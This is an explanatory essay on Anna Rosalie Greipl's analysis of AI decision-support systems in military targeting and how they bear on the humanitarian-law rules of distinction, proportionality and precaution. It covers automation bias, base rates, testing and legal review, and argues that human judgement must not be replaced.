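# Anna Rosalie Greipl on AI decision-support systems and the laws of distinction, proportionality and precaution

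## Greipl's work, the systems and the three rules

Anna Rosalie Greipl is a researcher in international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs how parties to an armed conflict may fight and whom they must protect. Much of her work concerns AI decision-support systems (AI DSS), computer tools that use AI to give people analyses, predictions or recommendations for their decisions. Her central claim is that when the law calls for a decision, such as whether a person or an object is a lawful target, the output of such a system "can inform but must not replace human judgement" (Zhou and Greipl, 2024, *Artificial intelligence in military decision-making*). Human judgement here means a person's own assessment of whether an attack is lawful, rather than approval of the system's output.

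Militaries already use these tools. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) describes AI moving rapidly into life-and-death decisions, from choosing targets to assessing likely civilian harm. Wobma, Tolppa and Mačák (2026), in *Symposium on Cyber, International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, name Gaza, Ukraine and Iran as places where military AI is shaping the fighting. Zhou and Greipl accept that a commander may use a computer's analysis to identify objects, choose weapons and estimate civilian harm. They object to anyone acting as a "human rubber stamp" by launching an attack based on the output alone.

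Greipl works at the Geneva Academy of International Humanitarian Law and Human Rights. She was previously a legal adviser on urban warfare at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect victims of armed conflict. In a December 2023 article in *The Military Law and the Law of War Review*, she asks whether AI could improve the protection of civilians in cities. The Geneva Graduate Institute also lists an article by her on criminal responsibility for crimes involving learning systems and another on the military use of biometrics. She defended her doctorate there on 26 June 2025, on the concept of the human decision-maker in IHL. According to the institute's interview with her, *Beyond the Binary* (2025), the thesis is under embargo until July 2028. A chapter by her is due in an Oxford University Press volume edited by Wobma and colleagues, who in July 2026 still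 called the book forthcoming.

The longest work on AI DSS under her name is a March 2024 report, *Artificial Intelligence and Related Technologies in Military Decision-Making*. It is based on two online workshops in November 2022, at which the ICRC and the Geneva Academy consulted experts. The workshops took place almost a year before the war in Gaza began, and so before the press reports about AI targeting there that now dominate the public discussion. Greipl drafted the report, with contributions from Neil Davison and Georgia Hinds of the ICRC, according to the Geneva Academy's announcement, *New Report on Artificial Intelligence and Related Technologies in Military Decision-Making* (2024). Its findings do not necessarily reflect the views of either body or of the experts who took part. The ICRC's own position is similar to the findings and holds that AI should support human decisions on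 the use of force and should not impair or replace them. The August 2024 post, by contrast, is a signed argument by Greipl and Wen Zhou, a legal adviser at the ICRC, with recommendations to states.

### What an AI decision-support system does

Decision-support systems predate the current wave of AI. For example, a program that calculates how far a bomb's blast will reach and how many people live within that distance is a decision-support system, though it may contain no AI. Zhou and Greipl focus on the newer AI tools, whose outputs inform decisions about "who or what to attack and where, when and how".

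In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025), of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, sort the tasks by what the user gets. A descriptive system indicates relevant information, for instance by filtering and flagging surveillance reports. A predictive system makes forecasts, such as how enemy troops will move. A prescriptive system recommends an action. Zhou and Greipl's examples relate more closely to the law: a tool that gathers what online sources reveal about the presence of civilians, a tool that predicts the danger a certain person or group poses, and a tool that recommends the weapon and method of attack likely to cause the least incidental harm. They advise particular caution with predictions and recommendations because, depending on the training data, it may be doubtful whether a military can lawfully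 rely on them when deciding to use force.

In practice, these categories are less distinct than they seem. A map that highlights eleven of four hundred buildings only describes, but it largely determines which buildings an analyst will examine that morning. A risk score for a man on a motorcycle is a prediction, but once a unit routinely strikes everyone above a certain score, it works as a recommendation, even though the software hasn't changed.

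Systems also differ in where their criteria come from. Engineers can write them by hand, for example by telling the system to flag any truck that stops twice in a week within 300 metres of a known launch site. An officer can read that rule, dispute it and see why it picked out a particular truck. With machine learning, developers instead supply examples, perhaps thousands of aerial images in which analysts have marked the rocket launchers, and an algorithm adjusts a very large set of numbers until the outputs match the marks. No one writes the criterion down, and it is hard to derive from the numbers. Such a system can deal with cases no engineer thought of, but its answers depend on how closely the examples resemble the war in which it is used. Zhou and Greipl point out that good examples are scarce in armed conflict, where conditions shift and adversaries try to deceive each other. Some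 systems keep learning after deployment, so they may label the same image differently in January and March. Zhou and Greipl think that militaries may have to restrict the use of these systems.

An autonomous weapon system is something else: a weapon that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. Greipl, in the Geneva Academy's announcement, stressed that decision-support systems raise "distinct legal and conceptual issues". One difference is the person in between. If an autonomous weapon misidentifies a bus as a troop carrier, Blanchard and Bruun explain, the attack can follow at once, whereas the same mistake by an AI DSS does harm only if somebody acts on it. The other difference is reach. An autonomous weapon does its work while a mission is under way, but an AI DSS can serve a staff from the first statement of aims to the damage assessment afterwards. (AI is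 not even essential to an autonomous weapon. Some classifications include landmines.)

Blanchard and Bruun add that the line can blur, depending on how a military uses the system. An officer who has a few seconds per target and approves nearly all of them is formally making decisions. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, also blurs the line. The definition of a decision-support system therefore assumes that a person really decides, and Greipl worries about whether that is so.

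### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949, sets out the rules most fully. Suppose an AI decision-support system flags a warehouse on the edge of a town as an ammunition store, and a commander must decide whether to bomb it.

The first rule, distinction, is set out in Article 48. Parties to a conflict must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct their operations only against combatants and military objectives. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it meets two conditions. It must, by its nature, location, purpose or use, "make an effective contribution to military action", and its destruction, capture or neutralisation must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A warehouse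 that the enemy emptied last month fails this test, however good the original intelligence was. Civilians are protected from attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities. In civil wars, according to the ICRC's online casebook, parties may likewise target only fighters, and civilians while they are directly participating.

Article 50(1) of the Protocol also requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about that person's status. Article 52(3) contains a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. An ordinary commercial warehouse would presumably qualify as well. Neither article defines doubt numerically, so if a system gives an 85 per cent probability that a target is military, that figure does not settle whether the remaining 15 per cent is doubt in the legal sense.

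If the warehouse is a military objective, proportionality still applies. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack that may be expected to cause incidental civilian death, injury or damage that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The words "expected" and "anticipated" mean that the commander has to weigh the harm and the advantage before the strike, based on what is known then. A low death toll afterwards does not justify a reckless decision. The assessment includes harm that nobody intends, such as harm to the night watchman and the family in the flat next door.

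Article 57 sets out the precautions in attack. It first requires constant care, in the conduct of military operations, to spare civilians and civilian objects. "Operations" is a wider term than "attacks", which Article 49 confines to acts of violence against the adversary, so this duty covers a planning staff and its use of software as well as the aircrew. "Those who plan or decide upon an attack" must also do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and refrain from attacking if they expect the harm to be excessive. In the example, this might mean sending a drone to look at the loading bay, waiting until the day shift has gone home, or using a smaller bomb. The attacker must give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. If another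 ammunition store in open country offers a similar advantage, the commander must choose the one whose destruction endangers civilians least. If it becomes clear that the warehouse is not a military objective, or that the harm would be excessive, the attacker must cancel or suspend the strike.

Greipl builds on the wording of that article in her Articles of War post, *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025). She treats the phrase "those who plan or decide upon an attack" as one of the few places where the law evidently implies that a human is responsible for compliance. IHL is otherwise addressed mainly to states.

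The word "feasible" makes the standard in Article 57 flexible. In a 1989 declaration reproduced by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, Algeria interpreted the word as depending on "the circumstances and the information and means available at the time". On that reading, better equipment can raise the standard. A headquarters with a reliable tool for mapping where civilians shelter can do more to verify a target than one without it, and it is hard to see how it could leave the tool unused and still claim to have done everything feasible. An AI DSS can therefore add to a commander's duties as well as help to meet them.

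The treaty had 175 ratifications as of June 2025, according to the encyclopaedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey did not sign. These absences matter for military AI because two of the three places Wobma and colleagues name are Gaza and Iran. Customary law binds these states instead. It consists of rules that arise from a general practice that states accept as law. Els Debuf, who headed the ICRC's project on customary law, told the Charity & Security Network that a customary rule binds even states that have not formally accepted it, provided that the practice behind it is widespread, representative and virtually uniform.

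The three rules have the status of customary law. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012), in *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)*, part of the ICRC's study of customary law, restate the proportionality rule in almost the words of the Protocol. They conclude that state practice has established it for both international and non-international conflicts, whereas the Protocol does not cover ordinary civil wars. Their chapter on *Precautions in Attack (Rules 15–21)* reaches the same conclusion about constant care and feasible precautions, and the ICRC's casebook links the protection of civilians from direct attack to Rule 6 of the study. Legal advisers in Washington and Jerusalem therefore work with much the same three rules as those in Paris, but they cannot rely on the treaty text to settle arguments over details.

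### From political guidance to the strike

Planning for the bombing of the warehouse begins long before an aircraft takes off. Blanchard and Bruun condense several published military doctrines into a cycle of four phases: setting the goals, developing targets and choosing the means to attack them, executing the mission, and assessing the result. These phases correspond loosely to the levels of command. Political leaders and the highest commanders decide what the campaign is for and what is off limits. Operational headquarters turn that guidance into target lists and match weapons to targets. At the tactical level, a crew or a battery finds the target and fires.

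Militaries can use an AI DSS at any of these points. It might forecast how an enemy will respond to a campaign against its supply lines, rank the warehouse above forty other candidates, recommend a munition, identify the building in live video or estimate the damage from images taken the next day. Zhou and Greipl find that militaries use such systems at many levels of command, for tasks ranging from strategic advice to weapons transport. The ICRC's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026) describes their growing use "upstream of the use of force", in planning attacks and anticipating harm. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (2025), Dorsey and Bo urge regulators to look beyond autonomous weapons because the legal and operational risks of decision support have received less attention.

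Force is used in the execution phase, but Blanchard and Bruun observe that the decision to use it can originate in any earlier phase. Zhou and Greipl warn that a single error can cascade when several systems feed one decision. One program labels the warehouse an ammunition store, a second ranks it based on that label, and a third estimates the civilian harm assuming that nobody lives in an ammunition store. The pilot receives a target supported by three computer analyses that all depend on one reading of one image. Greipl also sees potential benefits before the execution phase, arguing in her 2025 post that many of the ways AI could protect civilians lie in decisions well above the tactical level.

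How much time people have depends on the kind of targeting. In deliberate targeting, planners know about the target in advance and often work on it for days or weeks. They can compile a file, ask for more surveillance, and have a lawyer review the file and send it back. In dynamic targeting, the target turns up during the operation or too late for the planned list. For example, a rocket launcher rolls out of a garage and may be gone in ten minutes. The same people, or fewer, must then take the same legal steps in the time that remains. Speed is a large part of what militaries hope to gain from an AI DSS, so the system is most attractive in dynamic targeting, where the user has the least opportunity to question it.

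Deliberate targeting has its own weakness, because the information behind it can go out of date before the attack. A file on a warehouse may be correct when a lawyer approves it on Monday but wrong by Thursday if families from a shelled district have moved in. The duty to cancel or suspend an attack exists for such cases, and it still applies even if the target has passed every earlier check.

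## Judging who may be attacked and how much civilian harm is excessive

Someone has to decide if the law permits an attack on a target, whether the target comes from a week-old file or from live video. Much of what an AI DSS contributes to that decision is recognition, such as identifying a shape as a truck or a person as carrying a rifle. The March 2024 expert report that Greipl drafted distinguishes recognising an object from understanding its meaning. Its example is a system that identifies a person as "in military uniform" with 95 per cent confidence, which does not establish that anyone may attack the person.

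Even if the system correctly identifies a uniform, the person wearing it may not be a lawful target. A soldier who is lying wounded or standing with his hands up is *hors de combat* (out of the fight), and attacking him would be unlawful. The wearer may also be an army doctor or chaplain, whom the law protects, or a farmer in an army-surplus jacket. Many fighters in civil wars wear no uniform, so a low score doesn't show that someone is a civilian. The system's remaining 5 per cent of doubt is about clothing, so it doesn't measure the doubt about a person's status that the presumption in Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I concerns.

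It is harder still to judge whether a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities. The ICRC's guidance, which remains controversial, sets three conditions. The act must reach a certain threshold of harm, cause that harm directly, and have a "belligerent nexus", meaning roughly that the person acts to help one side against the other. Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, notes that an observer can establish the first two objectively but that the nexus depends heavily on intent. For example, a better camera may show whether a man digging beside a road at night is burying a bomb or mending an irrigation pipe, but it won't show why a driver gave a fighter a lift.

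### Predictions about a person

Greipl also objects to predictions, such as a score for the threat that someone poses. In the Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Systems and Humans in Military Decision-Making* (2024), she points out that these outputs rest on "the past behaviors of various other individuals". IHL requires a decision based on the present status or activity of the person being assessed. She thinks the word "prediction" makes this difference easy to miss, because it suggests that the software reasons about someone as a human would.

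A driver might take the same road three nights in a row with his phone off and stop at a house that a known commander also visits. Most people in the training data who did this were couriers for an armed group, so the system gives him a high score. He may be a courier, or he may be the commander's brother-in-law and have a flat phone battery.

Intelligence analysts make inferences of this kind too. They study a person's movements and contacts, which militaries call pattern-of-life analysis. In signature strikes, as Vestner describes them, forces attack people whose activities fit a behavioural profile without knowing who they are. An analyst who has watched forty couriers and thinks she has spotted another is also relying on other people's past behaviour, and it is hard to see how anyone could interpret evidence without doing so. Greipl's contrast is also too sharp if taken literally. The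 system usually does use data about this driver, and the rule that turns his movements into a score comes from data about other people.

The objection shows that people generalise too, but that doesn't make the score sufficient. A legal adviser can ask the analyst why the house matters, and the analyst can find out whether the driver has family there. With a learned model, often nobody can say which facts produced the score. Signature strikes are not a reassuring precedent either. Dorsey (2025), in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?*, writes that they reportedly relied on metadata and algorithms, often without direct human verification, and that this raised serious concerns about distinction. If the inference is too weak when an analyst makes it, using software to make it faster does not solve the problem.

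In her 2025 Articles of War post, Greipl accepts that a system's output, such as a threat score, is not itself a legal classification, but she denies that its effect is therefore minimal. She argues that outputs are likely to affect how people categorise a situation, even if indirectly, and that users may overlook how far statistical reasoning differs from the reasoning a legal rule requires. She does not measure the effect, but an officer who must classify a person will probably read an ambiguous phone call differently if the file is headed "high threat". Dorsey relates this to anchoring, the tendency of a first piece of information to pull later judgements towards it. In her example, an algorithm puts a person at the top of a target list, which influences everyone's view of that person's military value.

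### Data from a war

In war, a system may not even recognise what its developers meant it to recognise, because good training examples are scarce, as Zhou and Greipl describe. A model that learned to spot military trucks in a desert may do badly in a rainy town. Fighters also adapt. If they notice that pairs of motorcycles attract drones, they may switch to buses, and the old pattern will then mostly pick out civilians.

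Deception can also exploit the software directly. In a 2017 experiment, Anish Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle that an image classifier labelled a rifle. An enemy would presumably try to get a weapon labelled as something harmless.

To learn to distinguish fighters from civilians, a model needs correctly labelled past cases. Often the only basis for a label will be an earlier analyst's belief that a man was a fighter, and if the analyst was wrong, the model learns the mistake as a fact. Zhou and Greipl add that it is unclear whether militaries are investing enough in building and maintaining the datasets they need.

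Poor data affects some groups more than others. Zhou and Greipl warn of bias against people of a certain age, gender or ethnicity and against people with disabilities. Greipl's most developed example, in the Articles of War post, is a system that analyses how people walk to identify threats. A civilian who limps, uses an assistive device or behaves in a way not represented in the training data may register as a threat.

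She explains the mechanism in the Lieber Institute's *The Body Does Not Lie, or Does It?*, which is about military biometrics, the measurement of bodies and behaviour to identify people. If the training data contains too few people with a particular disability, the algorithm treats people with that disability as outliers. It may then flag them as threats when they are harmless, or miss a real risk. Greipl gives the example of a soldier who scans a civilian with autism, gets an ambiguous reading and takes the person for a possible enemy. The equipment can also fail before any algorithm runs, because designers build hand scanners for palms of a certain size and angle cameras for typical heights. People the equipment cannot register may miss out on targeted aid or an early warning.

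A human check may not catch these mistakes. Greipl expects them to pass unnoticed when the output matches what the soldier already assumes. A soldier who finds an unusual gait suspicious, for example, will see nothing to correct. She describes this as a risk and does not name a strike in which it happened.

Better engineering would help, and Greipl wants developers to involve people with disabilities in the design, record disability in their datasets and let a system fall back on another identifier, such as voice, when gait is unreliable. But she does not believe that technical fixes can remove all bias, because it also comes from the people who build the systems and interpret their outputs. War also changes how people walk while the model is in use, for example when they are hungry, carrying a child or wounded by shrapnel.

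### How many of the people flagged are fighters

Even a system with good data can mislead its users when fighters are rare. In a hypothetical example, a town has 10,000 inhabitants, of whom 100 are fighters. The system flags 90 of the fighters and 495 of the 9,900 civilians, or 5 per cent. Its developer could truthfully advertise that it finds 90 per cent of fighters and clears 95 per cent of civilians, but only 90 of the 585 people it flags are fighters, or about 15 per cent.

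| Invented case, 10,000 people | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Fighters among those flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Town with 100 fighters, 5% of civilians flagged | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Same town, 1% of civilians flagged | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| Front line with 5,000 fighters, 5% of civilians flagged | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |

The first and last rows describe the same software with the same error rates. A unit that tested it at the front would have good reason to trust it, but in the town most of the people it flagged would be civilians. Averages also hide the bias that worries Greipl. If 200 of the town's civilians limp and the system flags half of them, they account for 100 of the 495 false alarms, but the overall false-alarm rate is still 5 per cent.

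The output is still useful. The flagged group is much smaller than the town, and fighters are about fifteen times as common in it, so using it to choose whom to investigate further could save analysts weeks. But if it were used as a target list, most of the targets would be civilians.

Vestner, who heads the security and law programme at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, thinks numbers could also clarify the rule on doubt. Since the Protocol gives no figure, he suggests that armed forces could set a threshold, such as 80 per cent certainty that a presumed civilian is not one. The threshold could vary with the situation but never fall below 50 per cent. This would improve on the present position, in which one commander may accept 60 per cent certainty, another may insist on 95, and neither has to disclose the figure. Lawyers could at least challenge a published threshold. They could object,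 for example, that one in five of the people who only just meet an 80 per cent threshold is a civilian.

The right figure is hard to obtain. In the invented town, the system would reach 80 per cent only if it flagged no more than 22 of the 9,900 civilians. Calculating that limit requires knowing that the town contains 100 fighters, and an army doesn't have that kind of information. The confidence score on a screen is generally a different number, and whether it can serve as a safeguard depends on how users check it.

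### Whether "excessive" can be a formula

If the commander has established that the warehouse on the edge of town is an ammunition store, he or she must then judge whether the expected civilian harm from attacking it would be excessive.

According to Zhou and Greipl, AI performs well when people can translate a clearly defined goal into a mathematical problem, as in choosing a weapon. A system could compare the blast radius of a large bomb with that of a smaller one, and estimate how many people are likely to be in the flat next door at three in the morning. These questions have correct answers, even if nobody knows them before the strike, and investigators can later check how accurate the estimates were.

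Militaries already make such calculations. Vestner describes collateral damage estimation, which uses test data, past observations and modelling to estimate how many civilians an attack may kill or injure. The commander then decides whether that expected harm is acceptable. One American program estimates who lives in an area from the types of vehicles there.

Even if the estimate of four deaths at the warehouse is exactly right, whether four is excessive depends partly on the military advantage of destroying the ammunition. That advantage may be great if the shells are for guns that will fire on a town tomorrow, and very small if the enemy has already withdrawn the guns. And even when the whole staff agrees on the advantage, there is no common unit for weighing it against civilian deaths. Vestner cites the lawyer Yoram Dinstein, who compared military advantage and civilian casualties to apples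 and oranges, and the US Law of War Manual, which also describes the comparison as often being between unlike quantities and values. Zhou and Greipl go further, holding that the evaluations IHL requires "cannot be converted to mathematical formulas or numerical values".

Taylor Woodcock, a researcher in international law, reached a similar conclusion in an article summarised by the Asser Institute (2023). She considers the assessment contextual, qualitative and value-laden, and AI unfit to make it. One of her reasons is that a learning system would judge an attack by how well it matched correlations in the training data rather than by the attack's own circumstances. It is also unclear where suitable training data would come from. Developers would need many past attacks reliably labelled "proportionate" or "excessive", but Vestner reports that a 2016 expert meeting convened by the ICRC did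 little to clarify what "excessive" means.

Commanders do compare these things, though. One who would accept four deaths to destroy the store but not forty has put some sort of value on it, and a program could probably learn such values from a few hundred decisions and apply them more consistently than a tired commander. But it would reproduce past decisions, including any habit of accepting too much civilian harm, without establishing that they were lawful. Greipl's claim is therefore strongest as a claim about legal judgement, since someone still has to judge whether a formula's answer is right. In the Lieber Institute post, she prefers to ask how people who work with these systems can best uphold the law, rather than set humans against machines.

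### The case for calculation

Vestner describes a 2022 model by Tomasz Zurek and colleagues that treats incidental harm and military advantage as two values and compares them to determine whether the harm is excessive. The harm includes deaths, physical and mental injuries, and damage to civilian objects. The advantage depends on factors such as the ground gained, the disruption of enemy activities and the effect on enemy morale. The model gives each value a numerical weight for its relative importance and also accounts for probabilities.

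The weights still contain a value judgement, because somebody has to decide how much a broken enemy supply line counts against a child's injury. If a programmer or a headquarters sets them months in advance, the people deciding whether to attack the warehouse rely on the judgement of somebody who had never heard of that target. Those people still have the duty under Article 57, and it is doubtful that they can fulfil it by accepting the weights unexamined.

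Vestner mainly predicts that the current standard, that of a reasonable commander acting in good faith, will give way to statistical certainty at preset levels, because software needs exact parameters. He calls the two sides of this change the mechanisation of targeting and the objectivisation of the law. He also expects armies to start applying the new standard to attacks planned without AI, since using one set of definitions throughout is simpler. He thinks the result need not be less humane, because armed forces would still have to take human dignity into account.

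The best argument for this development is that it would force states to be explicit. Vestner observes that states like vague rules because these leave them room for manoeuvre. An army that had to write down that it would accept four civilian deaths for an ammunition store would face questions from allies, courts and its own soldiers that it can now avoid. If several states agreed on limits, the law would become more definite. Greipl's position is weaker here, because outsiders find it hard to check a judgement that nobody can express in numbers, and a commander can call almost any decision a judgement.

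Dorsey sees the same trend as Vestner but considers it an erosion of the law. She traces it to well before AI. In Vietnam, the US military used the Hamlet Evaluation System to measure how far it had pacified the countryside, using indicators such as enemy presence and government control. Subjective inputs and manipulated data made the figures unreliable. The habit of disregarding whatever is hard to measure became known as the McNamara fallacy, after Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary for much of the war.

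Her closest parallel to proportionality is the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian deaths above which a commander needed approval from higher up. It was never meant to define what the law allowed, but Dorsey argues that it worked as an anchor, so that harm below the number came to look acceptable and commanders had less reason to ask whether they could avoid it. In her account, attackers should assess proportionality last, after they have taken every feasible precaution and still expect some harm, but a numerical allowance encourages them to start there. The Pentagon had dropped the cut-off values from its doctrine by 2018.

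The cut-off has sometimes protected civilians, though. Dorsey reports that it was sometimes zero, which meant that any strike expected to kill a civilian had to go to a senior officer. Her claim about anchoring is also an inference from general psychology, and an experiment with commanders would make it more convincing. The effect of a cut-off seems to depend on whether reaching it prompts a harder look at the attack or staying below it ends the discussion.

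Dorsey still sees a role for measurement. She wants militaries to compare the civilian harm they expected with the harm they find afterwards, using the same categories, and to correct their estimates. Calculation works best for such estimates because militaries can check them against the facts. They cannot check in the same way a finding that four deaths were not excessive.

Even when the commander makes the final judgement, an estimate can distort it by leaving out some of the harm. Dorsey notes that existing models often omit secondary explosions and the knock-on effects of an attack. The ICRC stresses that a city's civilian infrastructure is deeply interconnected, so a strike that cuts a power cable may also stop the pumps that supply a hospital with water. Unless someone adds such harm by hand, it is counted as zero. For the warehouse, this could be the most serious error, since the figure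 of four may cover the blast of the bomb but not that of the ammunition inside.

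## Checking the system's output before relying on it

A commander who sees an estimate of four deaths from a strike on the warehouse can still ask whether it accounts for the ammunition inside. Other flaws are almost impossible to find at that stage. For example, a commander can't tell from a screen that the developers never tested the system at night. Some of the checking therefore has to happen before the system enters service.

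### Legal review and testing

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. Decision-support software does not clearly fit that wording because it does not injure anyone by itself. Zhou and Greipl want the legal review of a weapon system to include an AI DSS if the weapon incorporates the tool, or if the tool is part of how a military designs the weapon or expects to use it. They ask states to consider reviewing all other AI DSS that contribute to decisions to use force, "at a minimum as a matter of policy or good practice".

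The weaker request covers some of the most important software. A program that ranks suspected fighters for human analysts may have no link to any particular weapon, so a state could argue that it has no legal duty to review it. Zhou and Greipl also want reviews to consider how people tend to use the outputs and how much time pressure they face. A lawyer cannot learn either from the software alone. They warn that an AI DSS cannot improve a targeting policy that violates IHL, but may spread its harm faster and more widely.

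Testing has to match the task and the place. The March 2024 expert report gives the example of a tank recogniser that developers have tested only by day and in clear weather. A high score in that test is no evidence of how the system performs at dusk, in fog or in snow. A commander who wants to use it on a winter night needs a new test or another way of finding tanks. The same applies if the enemy starts covering its tanks with nets. No one can test every combination of conditions, so the tester has to record which ones the results cover, and the user has to know when current conditions are not among them.

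### Why users miss mistakes

Suppose a unit uses the tank recogniser in fog anyway, and the system labels a tractor as a tank. The system's opacity makes the mistake hard to spot. Greipl (2023), in *Data-driven Learning Systems and the Commission of International Crimes*, divides opacity into two problems: knowing what a system will do (predictability) and knowing why it does it (explainability). In deep learning, a single prediction may involve millions of mathematical operations, too many for a human to trace from input to output.

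Users form a rough idea of how a system works by watching how it behaves. Greipl observes that people get by this way in ordinary life, since most can boil water without knowing exactly how a kettle works. Conditions vary little between kitchens, but a soldier has to judge whether the battlefield still resembles the conditions in which the system was trained, and she thinks this is realistic only for extremely narrow tasks in very unusual battle spaces. She accepts that unpredictability is sometimes a strength, as when DeepMind's Go program beat champions with moves that experts called "alien". But a Go game has a clear winner, while users may never learn whether a surprising target recommendation was right, especially if the attack destroys the evidence.

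The user must then decide whether to question the label, and automation bias makes them less likely to do so. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) conclude in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that this bias can lead otherwise knowledgeable users to make "crucial and even obvious errors". Users may act on a wrong output or fail to act because the system gave no alert. For example, a planner might assume there is no clinic on a street because the software didn't mark one.

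The standard military example is the US Army's Patriot air-defence system in 2003. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents that killed three people. Failures of automated tracking and friend-or-foe identification contributed to the accidents. Established practice also favoured the automated settings, so individual psychology was only part of the problem.

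Rejecting a correct output can be just as deadly as accepting a wrong one. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress. A safeguard that only makes users more suspicious could therefore also lead to civilian deaths.

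### Experiments with aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn tested how people use such advice in an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, they did ten timed rounds, each giving them seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they answered, received a recommendation said to come from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the recommendation was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still being tested.

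People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among those with somewhat more background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn take this to suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But the figures include changes from wrong answers to right ones, so they measure the influence of the advice rather than the rate of mistakes.

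In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who had attended university and were no older than 25. The table covers the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer themselves.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Public | Cadets |
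| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of rounds | 1,592 | 516 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice, share of all these rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated rate of following the AI when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not change their answer when the AI was right, share of all these rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets were less than half as likely to make a mistake by following the AI. When the AI was wrong, they followed it about one time in twelve. The often-quoted figure of 3.9 per cent understates the danger because it also counts the rounds in which the AI was right.

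Kahn and colleagues interpret the last row as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject good advice from software, and conclude that it was far more common than automation bias in both groups. That conclusion looks doubtful. They say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but their total almost exactly matches the number of easier rounds with AI advice that the design would produce. If they counted all of those rounds, many of the people counted as rejecting correct advice had already given the right answer.

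The comparison between the groups also has weaknesses. The public took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets took it three years later. The public also had good reason to take advice, because their practice score was only 52 per cent, hardly better than guessing, against 77 per cent for the cadets. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and still found a difference, but they acknowledge that they cannot prove that military training caused it.

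It is also unclear whether the aircraft experiment overstates or understates the problem in a real headquarters. Participants' mistakes killed no one, and people may be more careful when the task is their own job. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, and the evidence was much weaker when experts did a task from their own work. But the experiment could also understate the problem, because it made everyone commit to an answer before seeing the advice, while an analyst who opens a file already marked "tank" sees the label before forming a judgment.

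### Speed and the number of targets

Checking takes time, and militaries buy these systems largely to save it. The annex to the March 2024 report cites a planning study in which the time needed fell from 16 hours to 20 minutes. Kahn and colleagues report that an American corps using the Maven Smart System, a targeting tool, needed twenty people to match a cell that had required more than 2,000 during the Iraq war.

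If planning takes 20 minutes instead of 16 hours, a staff could spend the time saved trying to prove the plan wrong. But a headquarters may decide to process more targets instead. For example, three reviewers who each work eight hours have 24 minutes for each of 60 targets. If the software produces 600 targets, they have 2.4 minutes for each, which is barely enough to open the file and too little to request another drone flight. To keep to 24 minutes per target, the headquarters would need 30 reviewers.

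Haste also makes cascading errors harder to stop. If another program gives a farmhouse a higher score because of the "tank" nearby, the person reviewing the farmhouse isn't shown the foggy image behind that label, and with 2.4 minutes for the review, she is unlikely to look for it.

When a human reviewer catches few of its errors, an AI DSS differs little in practice from an autonomous weapon system. Suppose the software wrongly recommends attacks on 100 civilians. A reviewer who catches 90 of the mistakes provides substantial protection, but one who catches only five leaves 95 people exposed to attack, nearly as many as if the weapon had acted alone. A court could still question the reviewer, and someone might intervene during the delay, but the civilians gain little from either.

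### What the user can check

Zhou and Greipl recommend that users cross-check an output against data from another source. This is probably the most useful safeguard if the second source is independent. If two sources each mistake one civilian in ten for a fighter and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong about only one civilian in a hundred. If both rely on the same phone records, the figure may stay close to one in ten, and the user will become more confident without good reason when they agree. For the tractor, a ground observer's report would be a better check than a second program's analysis of the same foggy image.

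Confidence scores help direct attention to doubtful cases only if they are accurate in the conditions of use. The tank recogniser may assign 95 per cent confidence to its identification of a tractor as a tank because its training data included no tractors in fog. Scores can also make people less careful. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that participants put in less effort when the AI's prediction had a high confidence score, even though they generally gave AI predictions too little weight. The best policy in that setting was to automate the high-confidence cases and leave the uncertain ones to people. That may be sensible for fact-checking, but in targeting it would remove human judgement from the cases in which a high-confidence mistake is hardest to catch.

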